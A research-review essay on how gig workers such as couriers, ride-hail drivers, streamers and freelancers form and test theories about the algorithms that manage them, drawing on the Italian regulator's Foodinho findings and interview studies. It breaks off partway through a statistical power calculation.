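# How platform workers theorise about the algorithms that manage them, and which explanations help them oversee those algorithms

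## Managed by software: what workers can see and what they need to know

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price, monitor, rate or end people's work. It is most familiar from ride-hailing and food delivery, where an app offers drivers and couriers jobs, calculates their pay and records their performance. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) introduced the term in *Working with Machines* after interviewing 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States, who had little direct contact with anyone at either company. Software assigned their passengers, showed them where fares were high, and tracked both the ratings passengers gave them and their acceptance rate, the share of offered jobs that a driver accepts. Such work is now common in the United States, where 9% of people earned money in 2024 from short-term tasks such as ridesharing and food delivery, according to a Federal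 Reserve report cited in *The New Architecture of Control* (Wu, 2026).

Drivers and couriers are affected parties: people a system makes decisions about, rather than those who build, buy or operate it. They rarely know the rules the software applies, so they form their own theories and act on them. An explanation from the platform might correct a mistaken theory, or it might only make a decision easier to accept. Distinguishing the two requires some detail about what the software does and what a worker could use an explanation for.

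### A shift in Florence

The best public account of such a system comes from an Italian investigation. In October 2022, the courier Sebastian Galassi died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery for Foodinho, the Italian company in the Glovo group. His account then received an automatic message announcing its deactivation. Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, inspected Foodinho's systems and published its findings in *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024). The findings are detailed enough to reconstruct an ordinary shift in the winter of 2022–23.

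Glovo's software began managing couriers days before they started work. At four o'clock every Monday and Thursday, Glovo opened its calendar of work slots, and couriers with a higher "excellence score" could book first. In Rome and Milan some slots filled every day, so a low score could mean less work. A courier who booked a slot had to check in between 25 minutes before it started and 10 minutes after. If she missed that window, the system recorded a no-show, although she could have cancelled without penalty up to a minute before the slot began.

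Foodinho listed five inputs to the software that assigns a courier her orders: her vehicle, her position, her distance from the pick-up point, the distance from there to the customer, and her phone's battery level. At a later inspection, staff mentioned others, including how much cash she is carrying. Garante Privacy found that Foodinho did not issue the notice Italian law required about its automated systems until May 2023, and that the notices it then issued were incomplete. Ride-hailing drivers in 2014 were not much better informed. Uber and Lyft showed them the passenger's name, picture, rating and location, and gave them about fifteen seconds to accept, but Lee and colleagues found no explanation in the app of why a driver had received a particular request.

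The order sets the start and end of the courier's route, and the platform stores the path she takes between them. The app also recorded her position while running in the background and, until August 2023, even when she had not opened it, although her privacy notice described tracking only during deliveries. Customers can also follow couriers on a map. In *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers of Chinese delivery platforms. They found that customers took a stationary dot to mean the courier was idle, and an indirect route to mean a detour for someone else's order. The couriers knew this and adjusted how they rode. One followed the platform's default navigation even though he knew faster shortcuts, because the shortcuts ran through places without signal, where he would disappear from the customer's screen.

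The Italian record contains less about pay. Foodinho used location data to calculate earnings, sent couriers messages about bonuses for booking particular slots, and could withdraw the so-called guarantee on a slot when orders went back for reassignment. Ride-hailing platforms also use dynamic pricing, in which software calculates fares and pay for each trip based on changing conditions instead of a fixed tariff. In 2014, drivers saw the result as coloured areas on a map, with only a broad explanation of supply and demand.

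After each delivery the customer can give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The courier sees the thumbs but cannot connect them to a customer or an order. They feed into the excellence score, which has four parts, each running from 0 to 5. In Florence the weights were:

score = 0.45 × orders delivered + 0.33 × customer feedback + 0.17 × high-demand hours + 0.05 × no-shows

The high-demand hours were generally dinner time on Saturday and Sunday, three hours each day. The score covered the courier's last 28 days of using the app, with recent days counting for more. The company rescaled each part of the score against the other couriers in the city.

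Finally, the software can lock her out of her account. It blocked accounts automatically when, for example, a document expired or a courier had to deposit the cash collected from customers. Permanent deactivation began with an email, and the courier had six days to reply while the account was suspended. In 2022 Foodinho blocked accounts 53,861 times and deactivated 6,369. By December, when the company gave the figure, 36,545 couriers had delivered at least one order that year, so there were roughly three blocks for every two couriers. The company maintained that people, not the system, decided on deactivations, but Garante Privacy was not persuaded that their involvement was meaningful.

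The regulator also imposed a €5 million fine, according to the EU agency Eurofound (2024). In February 2026 prosecutors placed Foodinho under judicial supervision in a labour-exploitation investigation, which put riders' average pay at €2.50 per delivery (Eurofound, 2026). Three months later Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2026), inspected the offices of Glovo and Deliveroo to check whether their public image matched their practices, including the algorithm.

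### Why she cannot see more

Opacity means not being able to see or understand how a system reached a decision. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

Platforms conceal some of how they manage workers. Uber and Lyft would not reveal the details of how they matched drivers with passengers, and it took outside researchers, Lee and colleagues, to find that factors other than distance could play a part. Platforms also deactivate workers without a clear reason, which *OpenCourier* (2025) treats as part of a general imbalance of information about tasks and fees.

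Technical illiteracy is a gap in the worker's training, and it can remain even after full disclosure. For example, the Glovo score rescales customer ratings. In the company's example, if the lowest value in the city is 4 and the highest is 5, the system stretches that range to run from 0 to 5. Assuming it does so evenly, a courier with a raw customer rating of 4.6 gets 3.0. If the worst-rated couriers then leave and the lowest value rises to 4.4, the same 4.6 becomes about 1.7, and the courier's overall score drops by more than 0.4 though nothing about her work has changed. Someone familiar with this kind of normalisation will see from the formula that this can happen, but most people would look for something they did wrong.

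Cognitive mismatch arises when a model combines so many variables that its workings cannot be broken down into steps a person can follow. Some platforms use machine-learning models like this to forecast demand or adjust pay. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even someone who understands a system in principle may be unable to examine it, because it has too many connections and weights.

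Each kind of opacity calls for a different remedy. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposes legislation that pushes decision-makers towards open systems for concealment, education and independent expert advice for illiteracy, and models that people can interpret, though they may be less accurate, for mismatch. If a platform blames complexity for something it is keeping secret, people will pursue the wrong remedy. Complexity is often a weak excuse. Wu notes that many management systems run on if-then rules, such as suspending a worker whose rating falls below a threshold. Glovo's score is a weighted sum that fits in a spreadsheet. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that operators can disclose a good deal even about complex models, so technical opacity "is often overstated".

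One discovery in the Italian case fits none of the three very well. Inspectors found a value called "rating" in the courier app's data, separate from the excellence score, and the company's representatives could not say what it meant. The value was left over from an older version and had been 4.5 for every courier in Italy since 2021. Nobody seems to have been hiding it, but a courier who came across it could have based a theory of how the app worked on a number that was the same for everyone.

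### Folk theories and mental models

DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, defines folk theories as "lay, socially-constructed conceptions of how a platform works", which people use to decide what to do on it. DeVito studied how LGBTQ+ people present themselves on social media, but the definition applies fairly easily to work. A folk theory is an informal causal account, often shared among users. It can be incomplete, and a person can rely on two contradictory theories and still get by.

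A delivery worker quoted in *DAIEM* (2025) would not cancel orders, even though the app sometimes assigned them from widely scattered areas, because "my rating would drop, reducing my future order volume". This is a folk theory because it links a cause to an effect and gives the worker a rule to follow. Such theories can be surprisingly hard to verify. Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, told the Italian regulator that reassigning an order had no effect on a courier's score. Yet its software listed "Many reassignments" as a possible reason for blocking an account (the company said it did not use that reason in Italy), and couriers who reassigned orders could lose the guarantee on a slot. A courier who believed that the app punishes people for giving orders back would therefore have been partly right, even if reassignments did not affect the score.

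A mental model is narrower because it is one person's working picture of a system, used to predict what the system will do. The two concepts overlap, and researchers do not always distinguish them, but an episode reported by Lee and colleagues shows the difference. Drivers shared the belief that the nearest driver gets the request, and Uber itself described assignment that way. One driver built a more specific model on this belief by tracking where the other cars were and working out who should get the next request. When a request came from more than ten minutes away, in an area where three other drivers should have been waiting, the driver concluded that the system had made a GPS error and declined the request. The driver may have been right, but passenger and driver ratings and log-in time also affected assignments, and the app offered no way to tell which factor explained this one.

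### One message, four explanations

Suppose the Florence courier opens the app on Monday and reads, "Your excellence score has fallen from 4.05 to 3.55." According to Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. By that standard the message would not be an explanation, just as "because I said so" does not explain to a child why there is no second piece of candy. The table shows four rewritten versions of the message, using invented figures and the real Florence weights. It leaves out the extra weight on recent days and the final rescaling.

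| Form | What it provides | The message rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Global | How the system decides in general | "In Florence your score combines orders delivered (45%), customer feedback (33%), high-demand hours (17%) and no-shows (5%) over your last 28 days on the app. We scale each part against the other couriers in the city." |
| Local | Why one particular decision came out as it did | "Your score fell by 0.50 because your customer feedback went down and you worked fewer high-demand hours." |
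| Factual | The factors that produced the outcome | "Your 3.55 comes from orders delivered (1.80), customer feedback (0.99), high-demand hours (0.51) and your no-show record (0.25)." |
| Counterfactual | What would have had to differ for the outcome to differ | "If you had worked your usual high-demand hours, your score would be 3.72." |

The labels "local" and "global" describe how much of the system an explanation covers, while "factual" and "counterfactual" describe what kind of statement it makes. An explanation can therefore have a label from each pair, and the last two messages in the table are also local.

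The four messages are useful for different things. The courier would learn from the global message that refused orders are not on the list. The counterfactual message gives her something to try next weekend, but it describes the past. Because of the rescaling, the same hours may earn her fewer points if other couriers work more. None of the four shows which customers were unhappy, or why.

All four could also be false. Besold and Uckelman allow that an everyday explanation need not be strictly true, so long as it approximates the truth. That is risky for someone trying to check a system, who must ask separately about an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what actually drove the decision.

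### What the explanation is for

Oversight by the people affected consists of five tasks that make different demands: predicting decisions, noticing errors, diagnosing causes, contesting outcomes and checking the system with others.

The courier needs to know the rule and its weights to predict whether one missed check-in on Thursday will matter when the calendar opens on Monday. To notice an error, she needs to see what the system has recorded about her. Foodinho's face-recognition check, for example, had a bug that closed the app midway and logged a failed attempt, which could lead to an unjustified block. A courier who saw only the block would have had no reason to suspect the log. Workers can spot some errors without help. Another worker in *DAIEM* reported that out of 30 deliveries in a day, at least five or six might still show as "pending" after he had marked them delivered, and he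 needed the correct status to be paid.

Diagnosis means finding which of several causes was at work. A fall in the score could come from her own riding, one spiteful customer, a software fault or a change in the rest of the fleet, and each calls for a different response. Contesting then requires evidence about a specific event, and someone with the power to change the result. Foodinho let couriers lodge a general complaint about their feedback. Garante Privacy observed that, without knowing which order a thumbs down referred to, they would find it extremely difficult to argue the point. The regulator had already fined the company €2.6 million in 2021, partly for failing to safeguard riders' right to contest automated decisions, as Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* records. (What the law obliges a platform to explain is a separate matter from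 what a courier can use.)

The fifth task is necessary because some faults can't be seen from a single account. A courier can't verify a score that depends on everyone else's figures by looking only at her own. The regulator warned that customer feedback can carry customers' prejudices into the score, and detecting this discrimination requires comparing many couriers' scores.

The list leaves out trust in the system and acceptance of its decisions, because people can accept a decision for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct. Another of the drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had gone as far as 17 miles for a passenger, believing that few drivers were out and "I just really am the closest". The driver may well have been right, but had no more means of checking than the driver who blamed the GPS, and each acted on whether the request made sense to them. There is still a case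 for including trust and acceptance. Besold and Uckelman hold that people subject to automated decisions need to accept bad outcomes on a personal level as well as understand them, and a courier who suspects that every order is a punishment will be miserable at work.

Acceptance can also reflect pressure, as with the worker who kept unwanted orders for fear of a lower rating. Trust can also harm others. In the study by Meng and colleagues, customers trusted the map, and one criticised a courier who was only passing through an area with a poor signal. Trust is worth having when it is based on checks that the system has passed. Asking participants in an experiment only whether an explanation made them trust a system more, or accept its decision, does not test any of the five tasks.

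## How workers build a theory of the algorithm

Workers usually start to theorise about the software that manages them when something surprises them. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes an Amazon warehouse worker whose managers kept mentioning, during the worker's first week, how many packages the worker had handled. The worker began to ask, "How do they know how many packages I've been doing?" and searched Google and online forums for an answer instead of asking a manager. The account comes from one of 16 interviews that Cheon carried out during two years of research in Amazon workers' online communities.

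After the surprise, a worker looks for cues, proposes a cause, and keeps or revises it as more evidence comes in. Another Amazon worker went through all these steps. Early on, managers scanned her badge and told her this stopped the computer from marking her as "off-task", so she assumed the computer tracked everything. Later she moved from picking items off shelves to carrying empty containers, and noticed that nobody scanned her badge any more. She asked her manager, who said that managers entered that work by hand. Her revised theory was that the computer could track jobs that involve scanning products, such as packing, but not jobs like restocking a station.

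Her change of job let her see the same system under different conditions, and someone who knew the answer was standing nearby. Many platform workers lack both of these advantages.

### Four levels of theory

The most detailed account of how people form and revise these theories comes from research on social media. In the summer of 2019, DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ users in the United States for seven weeks, choosing them because they had strong reasons to care who saw their posts. Someone who is out to friends but not to family can suffer harm if a post reaches the wrong people. Each week participants completed a different exercise, such as drawing how a post gets from them to the people who see it, or listing every change they had noticed on social platforms over the previous four years.

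All of them knew that some automatic process was involved, but their theories varied in how much of it they covered. DeVito distinguishes four levels. The right-hand column of the table adds equivalents for ride-hailing.

| Level | A theory about social media | A similar theory about ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic awareness | Something automatic affects my posts | Something automatic affects my work |
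| Causal powers | The platform picks which posts my friends see | The app picks which driver gets each request |
| Mechanistic fragments | Comments, type of content and other factors all count | Distance, ratings and time online all count |
| Mechanistic ordering | A post that quickly gets likes goes to the top of the feed, and other posts go to a niche audience | The app tries nearby drivers first, then searches further out for those who have waited longest |

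Participants' level affected what they did next. Those at the first two levels, whom DeVito calls functional theorists, mostly adjusted habits they already had. One of them, whose audience seemed to have shrunk, tried new kinds of content and posted more often. Those at the upper two levels, the structural theorists, tried to influence the mechanism itself. One of them, who concluded that a platform had begun to favour celebrities and influencers, rearranged their network of contacts to signal that they did not belong to that group. Structural theorists generally managed to adapt, while functional theorists sometimes gave up.

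A worker who wants to predict decisions probably needs a theory near the top level, because a list of factors does not show which matters more when they conflict. But the levels measure how detailed a theory is, not whether it is true, so a driver with an elaborate but completely mistaken theory would rank above one who correctly believes only that the app makes the decisions. DeVito deliberately treated real and imagined changes alike, reasoning that people act on what they believe.

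### Noticing that something has changed

DeVito calls the cues that alert people to a change "tipoffs". Some come from inside the platform, such as a fall in likes, and some from outside, such as a news story or a friend's remark. Functional theorists tended to notice changes in what appeared in their feeds or in what the platform removed. Structural theorists paid more attention to how much engagement their own posts received, and more often learned of changes from friends and the press.

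Participants found it harder to tell what kind of change they were seeing. When DeVito asked them to list changes to the algorithm, slightly under half of their answers were changes to visible features of the site. One participant, who was getting fewer reactions than five years earlier, wrote, "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" Either would produce the same drop. Similarly, a courier who gets fewer orders than last Tuesday can't easily tell whether the platform changed how it assigns work or people ordered less food.

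Participants rarely discarded a theory when a platform changed. They rearranged the factors they already believed in, gave some more weight, and looked for information that would support the new version. DeVito describes this as a loop in which people use a provisional theory to decide what to look for, then alter the theory based on what they find. A few ran deliberate experiments, but none took up a radically new way of behaving.

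They also saw adapting as work, and did not always think it worth doing. One participant spent at most an hour on each change. Their choices depended largely on what DeVito calls platform spirit, a person's sense of what a platform is and what it is for. After Tumblr banned pornography and nudity, a participant who had valued it as a place for sexual expression left. The same participant thought Facebook had lost touch with its mission of connecting people, but had too many important contacts there to leave, and so used it less. A small group of structural theorists stayed and resisted. One believed that Facebook had started choosing which friends were worth seeing, and responded by looking up neglected friends and liking their old posts, to send the algorithm contrary signals.

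### What may not carry over to paid work

DeVito excluded people who had worked, or hoped to work, as influencers or social media professionals, so no participant had an income from posting to protect. This matters most for the choice between adapting, cutting back and leaving. Some participants stopped posting for a while until they understood a change. A courier who stops working for a while loses her earnings, and under Glovo's formula in Florence she would also lose points for orders delivered and high-demand hours.

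Platform spirit may be weaker at work too. DeVito points out that a business task usually has little personal meaning, and failing to finish a spreadsheet for an employer doesn't threaten anyone's identity. But gig platforms attract people with a promise. Many of the Uber and Lyft drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed had signed up for the flexibility, and some mainly for company. A driver who joined to be independent might well see a penalty for declining jobs as a betrayal, much as the Tumblr user saw the ban. DeVito's study can't settle this, but it gives a reason to ask workers what they think the platform is for as well as how they think it works.

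### One driver's theory, in three stages

In *Algorithm Sensemaking*, Möhlmann, Alves de Lima Salge and Marabelli (2023) used a case study of Uber to develop an account specifically for paid work. They drew on the organisational theorist Karl Weick's idea that people make sense of a confusing situation in three stages. In enactment, people act and focus on part of what happens. In selection, they settle on an interpretation, and in retention, they store it for later use. Möhlmann and colleagues argue that this process links the tensions workers perceive in their work to how they respond. If so, two drivers could respond quite differently to the same puzzling request because they interpreted it differently.

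The driver Lee and colleagues interviewed who blamed a distant request on a GPS error illustrates all three stages. Enactment began before the request arrived, because between passengers the driver closely watched where the other cars were. Without that habit, the driver would have found a distant pick-up annoying but not puzzling. In selection, the driver weighed two explanations: either three closer drivers had all passed on the ride, or the system had got the locations wrong. The driver thought the first "highly unlikely" and so chose the second. The driver does not seem to have considered that the system might use factors besides distance.

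The driver showed retention by telling the story as a general rule about what it means when three cars are waiting in one area and a request from there reaches a driver in another. The driver could apply that rule again, but declining the ride gave no evidence of whether it was right.

Some Lyft drivers also suspected an error when they received distant requests, and some thought that drivers with higher ratings got priority. One driver knew that Lyft searched a wider radius the longer a driver had been waiting. He avoided distant requests by switching the app off and on at traffic signals to keep his radius small. Drivers who did not know this had to make an uneconomical journey or decline it and damage their acceptance rate. Lee and colleagues do not report how he learned about the radius.

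Customers form theories too. *Algorithm Sensemaking In Digital Labour Platforms* (Ishara Senaratne, Fielt and colleagues, 2026) applied the same three stages to Uber's customers and found similarities to workers as well as differences. Workers and customers can also misread each other. Drivers told Lee and colleagues that passengers rated them as they would a film or a restaurant, where perfect scores are rare, but most of the 12 passengers in the study said they were more lenient with drivers than with products. The passengers may have overstated their leniency, but drivers had no direct way to check. A driver who thinks passengers rate harshly will interpret a 4.7 differently from one who thinks they are lenient.

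Nearly all of this evidence comes from interviews, so it is hard to know how common each kind of reasoning is. Xu and Grant have proposed a questionnaire to measure how much effort workers put into each of the three stages, and plan to test whether the algorithm's opacity and workers' confidence with technology affect that effort.

### A faulty system or a tool of control

The driver who suspected the GPS assumed that the system was meant to send the nearest car and had failed. Someone else looking at the same screen could conclude that the company had sent the distant request on purpose, perhaps to keep drivers available across the whole city. They would disagree about whether the software is a neutral dispatcher that sometimes breaks down or a way of controlling drivers.

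*Not knowing as pedagogy*, Zia's study of ride-hailing drivers in Delhi, takes a view close to the second. It argues that the platforms maintain a "deliberate regime of information invisibility and control", which keeps drivers alert and benefits the companies. Some drivers are undecided. One told Lee and colleagues that Uber was "very close lipped about what actually happens" and wondered who knew what went on behind the scenes. This driver suspected that the stated rule was incomplete but had no motive in mind.

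Whether a worker thinks the algorithm is neutral affects what she does with her theory. If she sees it as neutral but faulty, it makes sense to report the error, or to decline the job and wait for a better one. If she sees it as a tool of control, reporting errors looks naive, and she has more reason to hide what she is doing or to compare notes with other workers.

How a worker builds her theory may also affect whether new information changes her mind. *The social construction of algorithms and the limits of algorithmic transparency* (Heiland and Sommer, 2025), a study of platform food delivery, concludes that people may go on acting on alternative theories even after a platform has achieved transparency. *The Social Construction of Algorithms*, Heiland's description of a related project, starts from the assumption that an algorithm has its effects only through the people who carry out its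 instructions, and that their understanding of it influences how they do so. If that is right, a false belief that most couriers share can affect how they make deliveries.

Couriers may hold on to their own theories because a disclosure usually describes a mechanism, while their doubts may be about motives. Glovo's formula shows how much high-demand hours count, but not why the company chose that weight. Scepticism can also be justified, as Foodinho's 2023 notices were incomplete.

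### What workers learn from each other

Drivers who rarely meet at work talk to each other in online forums. All the drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed mentioned these forums, which were their main source of knowledge about the job. The researchers also analysed 128 forum posts and found that the forums helped much more with some questions than with others.

They worked well for ratings. One new driver asked how to improve a rating of 4.63 after 38 rides. Within two hours she had about 50 comments, with suggestions such as working downtown during the day, where there were many short rides. Experienced drivers also told her that her rating would settle down over time. Each bad rating does matter less as rides accumulate. If every passenger leaves a rating, one star instead of five lowers an average over 38 rides by about 0.11, but over 200 rides by only 0.02. People who had asked for advice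 often reported back that it had worked.

Questions about assignment and surge pricing (Uber's name for dynamic pricing) got less useful answers. One driver complained of being sent across the city although other cars were closer to the passenger. Other drivers sympathised, and one joked about it, but nobody could explain the assignment. Others made fun of a surge area that extended into a lake, or nicknamed the coloured shapes on the map "Surgemon". Company representatives occasionally answered questions, but newer posts soon buried their replies.

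The difference probably lies in what the members had seen for themselves. Any experienced driver has watched a rating rise and fall over hundreds of rides. No driver has seen how the system compares all the nearby cars for a single request, so a thousand drivers swapping stories may still lack the relevant facts. (Pooling their records is another matter.)

Workers also differ in how well they can use what they learn. In an ethnography of food delivery, Bonifacio compared two groups of workers with unequal cultural and economic resources and found that the inequality carried over into how they worked with the platforms, with some developing a reactive approach and others a strategic one. Even the strategic workers did more to optimise their own performance than to resist control, and the platforms had to some extent foreseen and tolerated their methods. A worker can therefore have a good theory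 of the algorithm and still use it largely to do what the company wants.

### Theories taught by agencies

In China's live-streaming industry, many workers learn about the algorithm from multi-channel networks, which are agencies that recruit, train and manage streamers. These agencies have a stake in what newcomers believe, which forum members usually don't. Most of the streamers have no base salary and rely on gifts from viewers, so their income depends on how widely the platform recommends their broadcasts.

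Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Algorithmic Authority*, spent nine months of 2023 observing three such agencies in Beijing and Changsha. They also interviewed 24 streamers, 7 former streamers and 13 agency staff. The staff had no inside knowledge of the algorithm. They compared results across their streamers, exchanged rumours with other agencies, and arrived at rules of thumb, for example that the platform would not recommend a stream shorter than 40 minutes. Among themselves they admitted that these rules often failed. One manager called the process "highly random" and said the agency dealt with this by recruiting many attractive newcomers, giving each some equipment, and putting resources into the few the algorithm picked.

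Agencies gave streamers a different account, telling them that the algorithm was fair and rewarded effort. Seven streamers recalled hearing at their induction that it "doesn't care who you are". This appealed especially to groups that faced discrimination in other jobs, including women and migrants from the countryside. The agencies, which rented and sold equipment, also taught that good equipment led to recommendations. A technician said that if a streamer never earned enough to buy equipment, "at least we make money from the rentals". Streamers paid 4,000 yuan through an agency for a professional microphone with a mixing console and technical support, when the market price of the microphone alone was about 2,500 yuan.

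Streamers had difficulty finding out that the theory was wrong. One bought a camera for 10,000 yuan on his agency's advice and saw no improvement. The agency then suggested that the problem might be his makeup or his background. There was always another factor to blame that the streamer could pay or work to improve. Successes also seemed to confirm the theory. If the platform picks a few streamers more or less at random and all of them have followed the agency's advice, every success will look like proof that the advice works.

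Most of the streamers complied, at least at first. Some began to doubt but continued. One said she knew something was off but carried on because she didn't want to waste her earlier effort. Others left. Streamers could still believe the theory after leaving their agency. One woman left hers after six months and streamed alone for another six, still expecting steady work to pay off, before she gave up. A man who left his agency gained most of his roughly 28,000 followers on his own, which shows that agency support was not essential, though he eventually quit too.

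The agencies invented only part of what they taught. A stable connection and clear sound do improve a broadcast, and some staff believed that their advice helped most streamers on average. The agencies also helped Xiao and colleagues find interviewees, and one of the researchers wrote technical reports for several agencies. These ties help explain why staff spoke frankly about randomness. The former streamers no longer had a contract to protect, so their accounts are a useful check on the other interviews.

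### Which cues depend on the workplace

In nearly every kind of work, people start to theorise when the number they are judged by doesn't match the effort they think they have made, or when a colleague seems to do better for no obvious reason. The number is a rate for warehouse workers, a rating or an acceptance rate for drivers, and viewing figures for streamers. Amazon workers in the online communities that Cheon followed said the rate for newly hired pickers was more than 200 items an hour, and 420 in peak season, and they often asked each other how to keep up.

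Other cues exist only in particular workplaces. Drivers could see nearby cars on a map, so a distant request could seem wrong to them. Warehouse workers learn a good deal about what the system records from scanning, which varies with the job. One worker who taught others had to enter a code by hand, or the computer would have shown her as idle. Warehouse workers can also ask a manager in person, although Cheon and Erickson found that some preferred to search online. Their interviewees may have been unusually curious, since Cheon recruited them from online forums and many of the people she approached refused, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or suspected that she worked for Amazon.

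Drivers' experience of an app depends partly on where they work, even when they use the same one. In American cities where surge pricing covered the whole city, some drivers went out to work when they received a notification. Where it applied by neighbourhood, a driver could reach a coloured zone on the map and find that the higher price had already gone, or receive a request from outside the zone at the normal fare. More than half of the drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed did not let surge information influence them. One, who had lived in the same city for 35 years, trusted that experience more than a map whose workings nobody had explained. Information about passengers varied too. The American apps identified the passenger before a driver accepted a request, whereas Zia describes platforms in Delhi that decided drivers needed little or no information about users.

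A theory that fits its surroundings can also stop working because workers have used it successfully. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta et al., 2026) examines workers' tactics from the platforms' side and argues that platforms continually adapt to them, which may leave workers less room to act over time. If Lyft noticed drivers switching off at traffic signals to keep their search radius small, it could stop resetting the radius. Drivers would then get distant requests again, and nothing on the screen would show them why.

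## How workers test a theory alone, and why the tests mislead

A worker who suspects that the app punishes a habit can change the habit and see what happens. One Uber driver did this with UberPool, a shared service in which a driver may have to detour to pick up more passengers. PBS quotes the driver as saying that "after about 2-3 days of ignoring them you will not receive anymore". The driver had received no pool requests for months, and guessed that Uber meant this as a punishment. Months without a request are unlikely to be chance, so something had probably changed, but the test did not show Uber's motive. Uber might have taken the refusals as a preference, or might have had few shared rides to offer in that area.

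Logging off and on is a quicker test because a driver can repeat it many times in a shift, like the Lyft driver who reset his search radius at traffic signals. But the driver and competing drivers have usually moved between requests.

Some tests change several things at once. The Rideshare Guy's *I Let the Uber Algorithm Boss Me Around* describes a driver's attempt to accept 30 requests in a row over one weekend. On Saturday the driver switched to a "plan B" to collect bonuses and made $38 per hour online. The driver credited the change of plan, so the figure is weak evidence of what the driver would have earned just by accepting every request.

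In 2021 some DoorDash drivers urged others to decline the lowest-paid deliveries so that the app would offer higher pay, a campaign called #DeclineNow that Marketplace covered in *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay?* (2021). A driver who tries this alone can easily be misled by the results. Suppose offers vary at random between $3 and $12, and she declines everything under $5. The next offer will usually be better even if the app ignores refusals, because most offers are better than the ones she declines. To test the theory, she would have to compare offers that follow a refusal with offers that follow an acceptance, and few people keep that kind of record.

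Drivers can also ask passengers what they paid, to work out the platform's take rate (the share of the customer's payment that it keeps). But that rate may apply only to that trip. In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers check dozens of routes in 18 states. Its report, *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, found that customers saw very different prices for the same ride at the same time. If a driver earns $12 and the passenger pays $20, the platform keeps 40%. If another passenger pays $16 for the same ride and the driver still earns $12, the platform keeps 25%.

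### Phones on one table

Drivers who compare phones side by side remove the two most troublesome differences between them, time and place. Michigan Public's *When your boss is an algorithm* (2023) describes two brothers who drove for Uber and tried this in one room. The app showed them nearly identical jobs but offered one of them slightly more money, and they could only guess why.

The news organisation More Perfect Union ran a larger version with seven drivers in West Hollywood. They had to be in the same place to get the same requests, as Moore (2024) points out in *The Game is Rigged*. Gardner's *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room* reports that in about 45 minutes, Uber sent the same ride to more than one driver 46 times and offered at least one driver less in 29 of those cases. The average gap was 12 cents. It also reports that Lyft sent 32 shared rides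 in about 15 minutes, and the pay differed on 31 of them, by an average of $1.54 between the highest and lowest offers. Other drivers have had similar results with both apps, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*.

These tests are good evidence that drivers can get different offers for the same ride, but much weaker evidence of why. The law professor Veena Dubal argues that the apps personalise pay using what they have learned about each driver, a practice she calls algorithmic wage discrimination. Uber told Michigan Public that it does not personalise fares, and that it ignores acceptance rate, total earnings and trip history when it calculates them. It mentioned a $1 bonus per ride for electric vehicles, but a bonus of that size can't easily account for a gap of a few cents. Random variation and personalisation would both produce small gaps,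 and seven drivers who differ in their cars, ratings and histories are too few to separate one cause from another.

In the Uber results, the gap between offers was 7 cents when two drivers got different offers and 15 cents when more than three did. This difference is less suspicious than it looks, because the gap between the highest and lowest numbers in a set tends to grow as you add more numbers, even random ones.

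The brothers could have tested one specific cause by having one of them decline most of his offers for a month while the other carried on as before, then comparing phones again and swapping roles. Each would have had a month of poor earnings.

### Freelancers with a hidden rating

Freelancers who sell their services online find it harder to test their theories, because no two of them do the same project for the same client. For *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied one labour platform for more than three years through interviews, archival data and observation as a registered user. The platform at first rated freelancers by their clients' scores, giving more weight to higher-value projects. Nearly everyone ended up close to five stars, which made the rating useless for telling them apart, so the platform introduced a new score with hidden criteria.

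After that, a freelancer might finish a project and see her score rise, fall or stay the same. It could fall even if she had noticed nothing wrong. One of the highest-rated freelancers compared this to being graded in a class without knowing the criteria.

Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others restricted what they did on the platform. Rahman found that the choice depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had already dropped. Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* reports that highly rated freelancers who got much of their income from the platform tended to experiment if their score had recently fallen, to recover it. The others in this group tended to restrict their activity to protect the score they had.

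The two responses overlap somewhat. Gaskell counts moving clients off the platform as a way of restricting activity. Rahman's *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021) reports that freelancers who depended on the platform did this after their scores fell, although it could get their accounts suspended. Freelancers who did not depend on it looked for work elsewhere, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients.

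Experience did not help much, and the most successful freelancers were no better than others at working out the algorithm. When freelancers thought they had the answer, they struggled to confirm it because the algorithm had changed or seemed to work differently for someone else. In *Invisible cages* (2019), the dissertation that preceded the article, Rahman called their behaviour "superstitious reactivity" because they could never verify whether their actions had made a difference.

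Freelancers who experiment after their score falls may also be misled by the timing. If a score falls partly through bad luck, it will probably recover somewhat whatever the freelancer does next. Someone who starts sending clients daily updates just after a fall may well see her score improve and credit the updates. A freelancer who avoids experimenting after a good run doesn't make that mistake, but she doesn't learn what raises the score.

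### How long a fair test takes

Suppose a driver wants to know how much evidence she needs to test her suspicion that declining jobs cuts her offers from the usual 4 an hour to 3. She plans to spend some hours accepting nearly every job and the same number declining freely, then compare the offer rates.

The simplest model of offers is a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. If she spends T hours in each condition, the difference between her two hourly rates therefore has a variance of (4 + 3) ÷ T. By convention, she might accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For that, the true difference of 1 offer an hour must be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% power). This gives:

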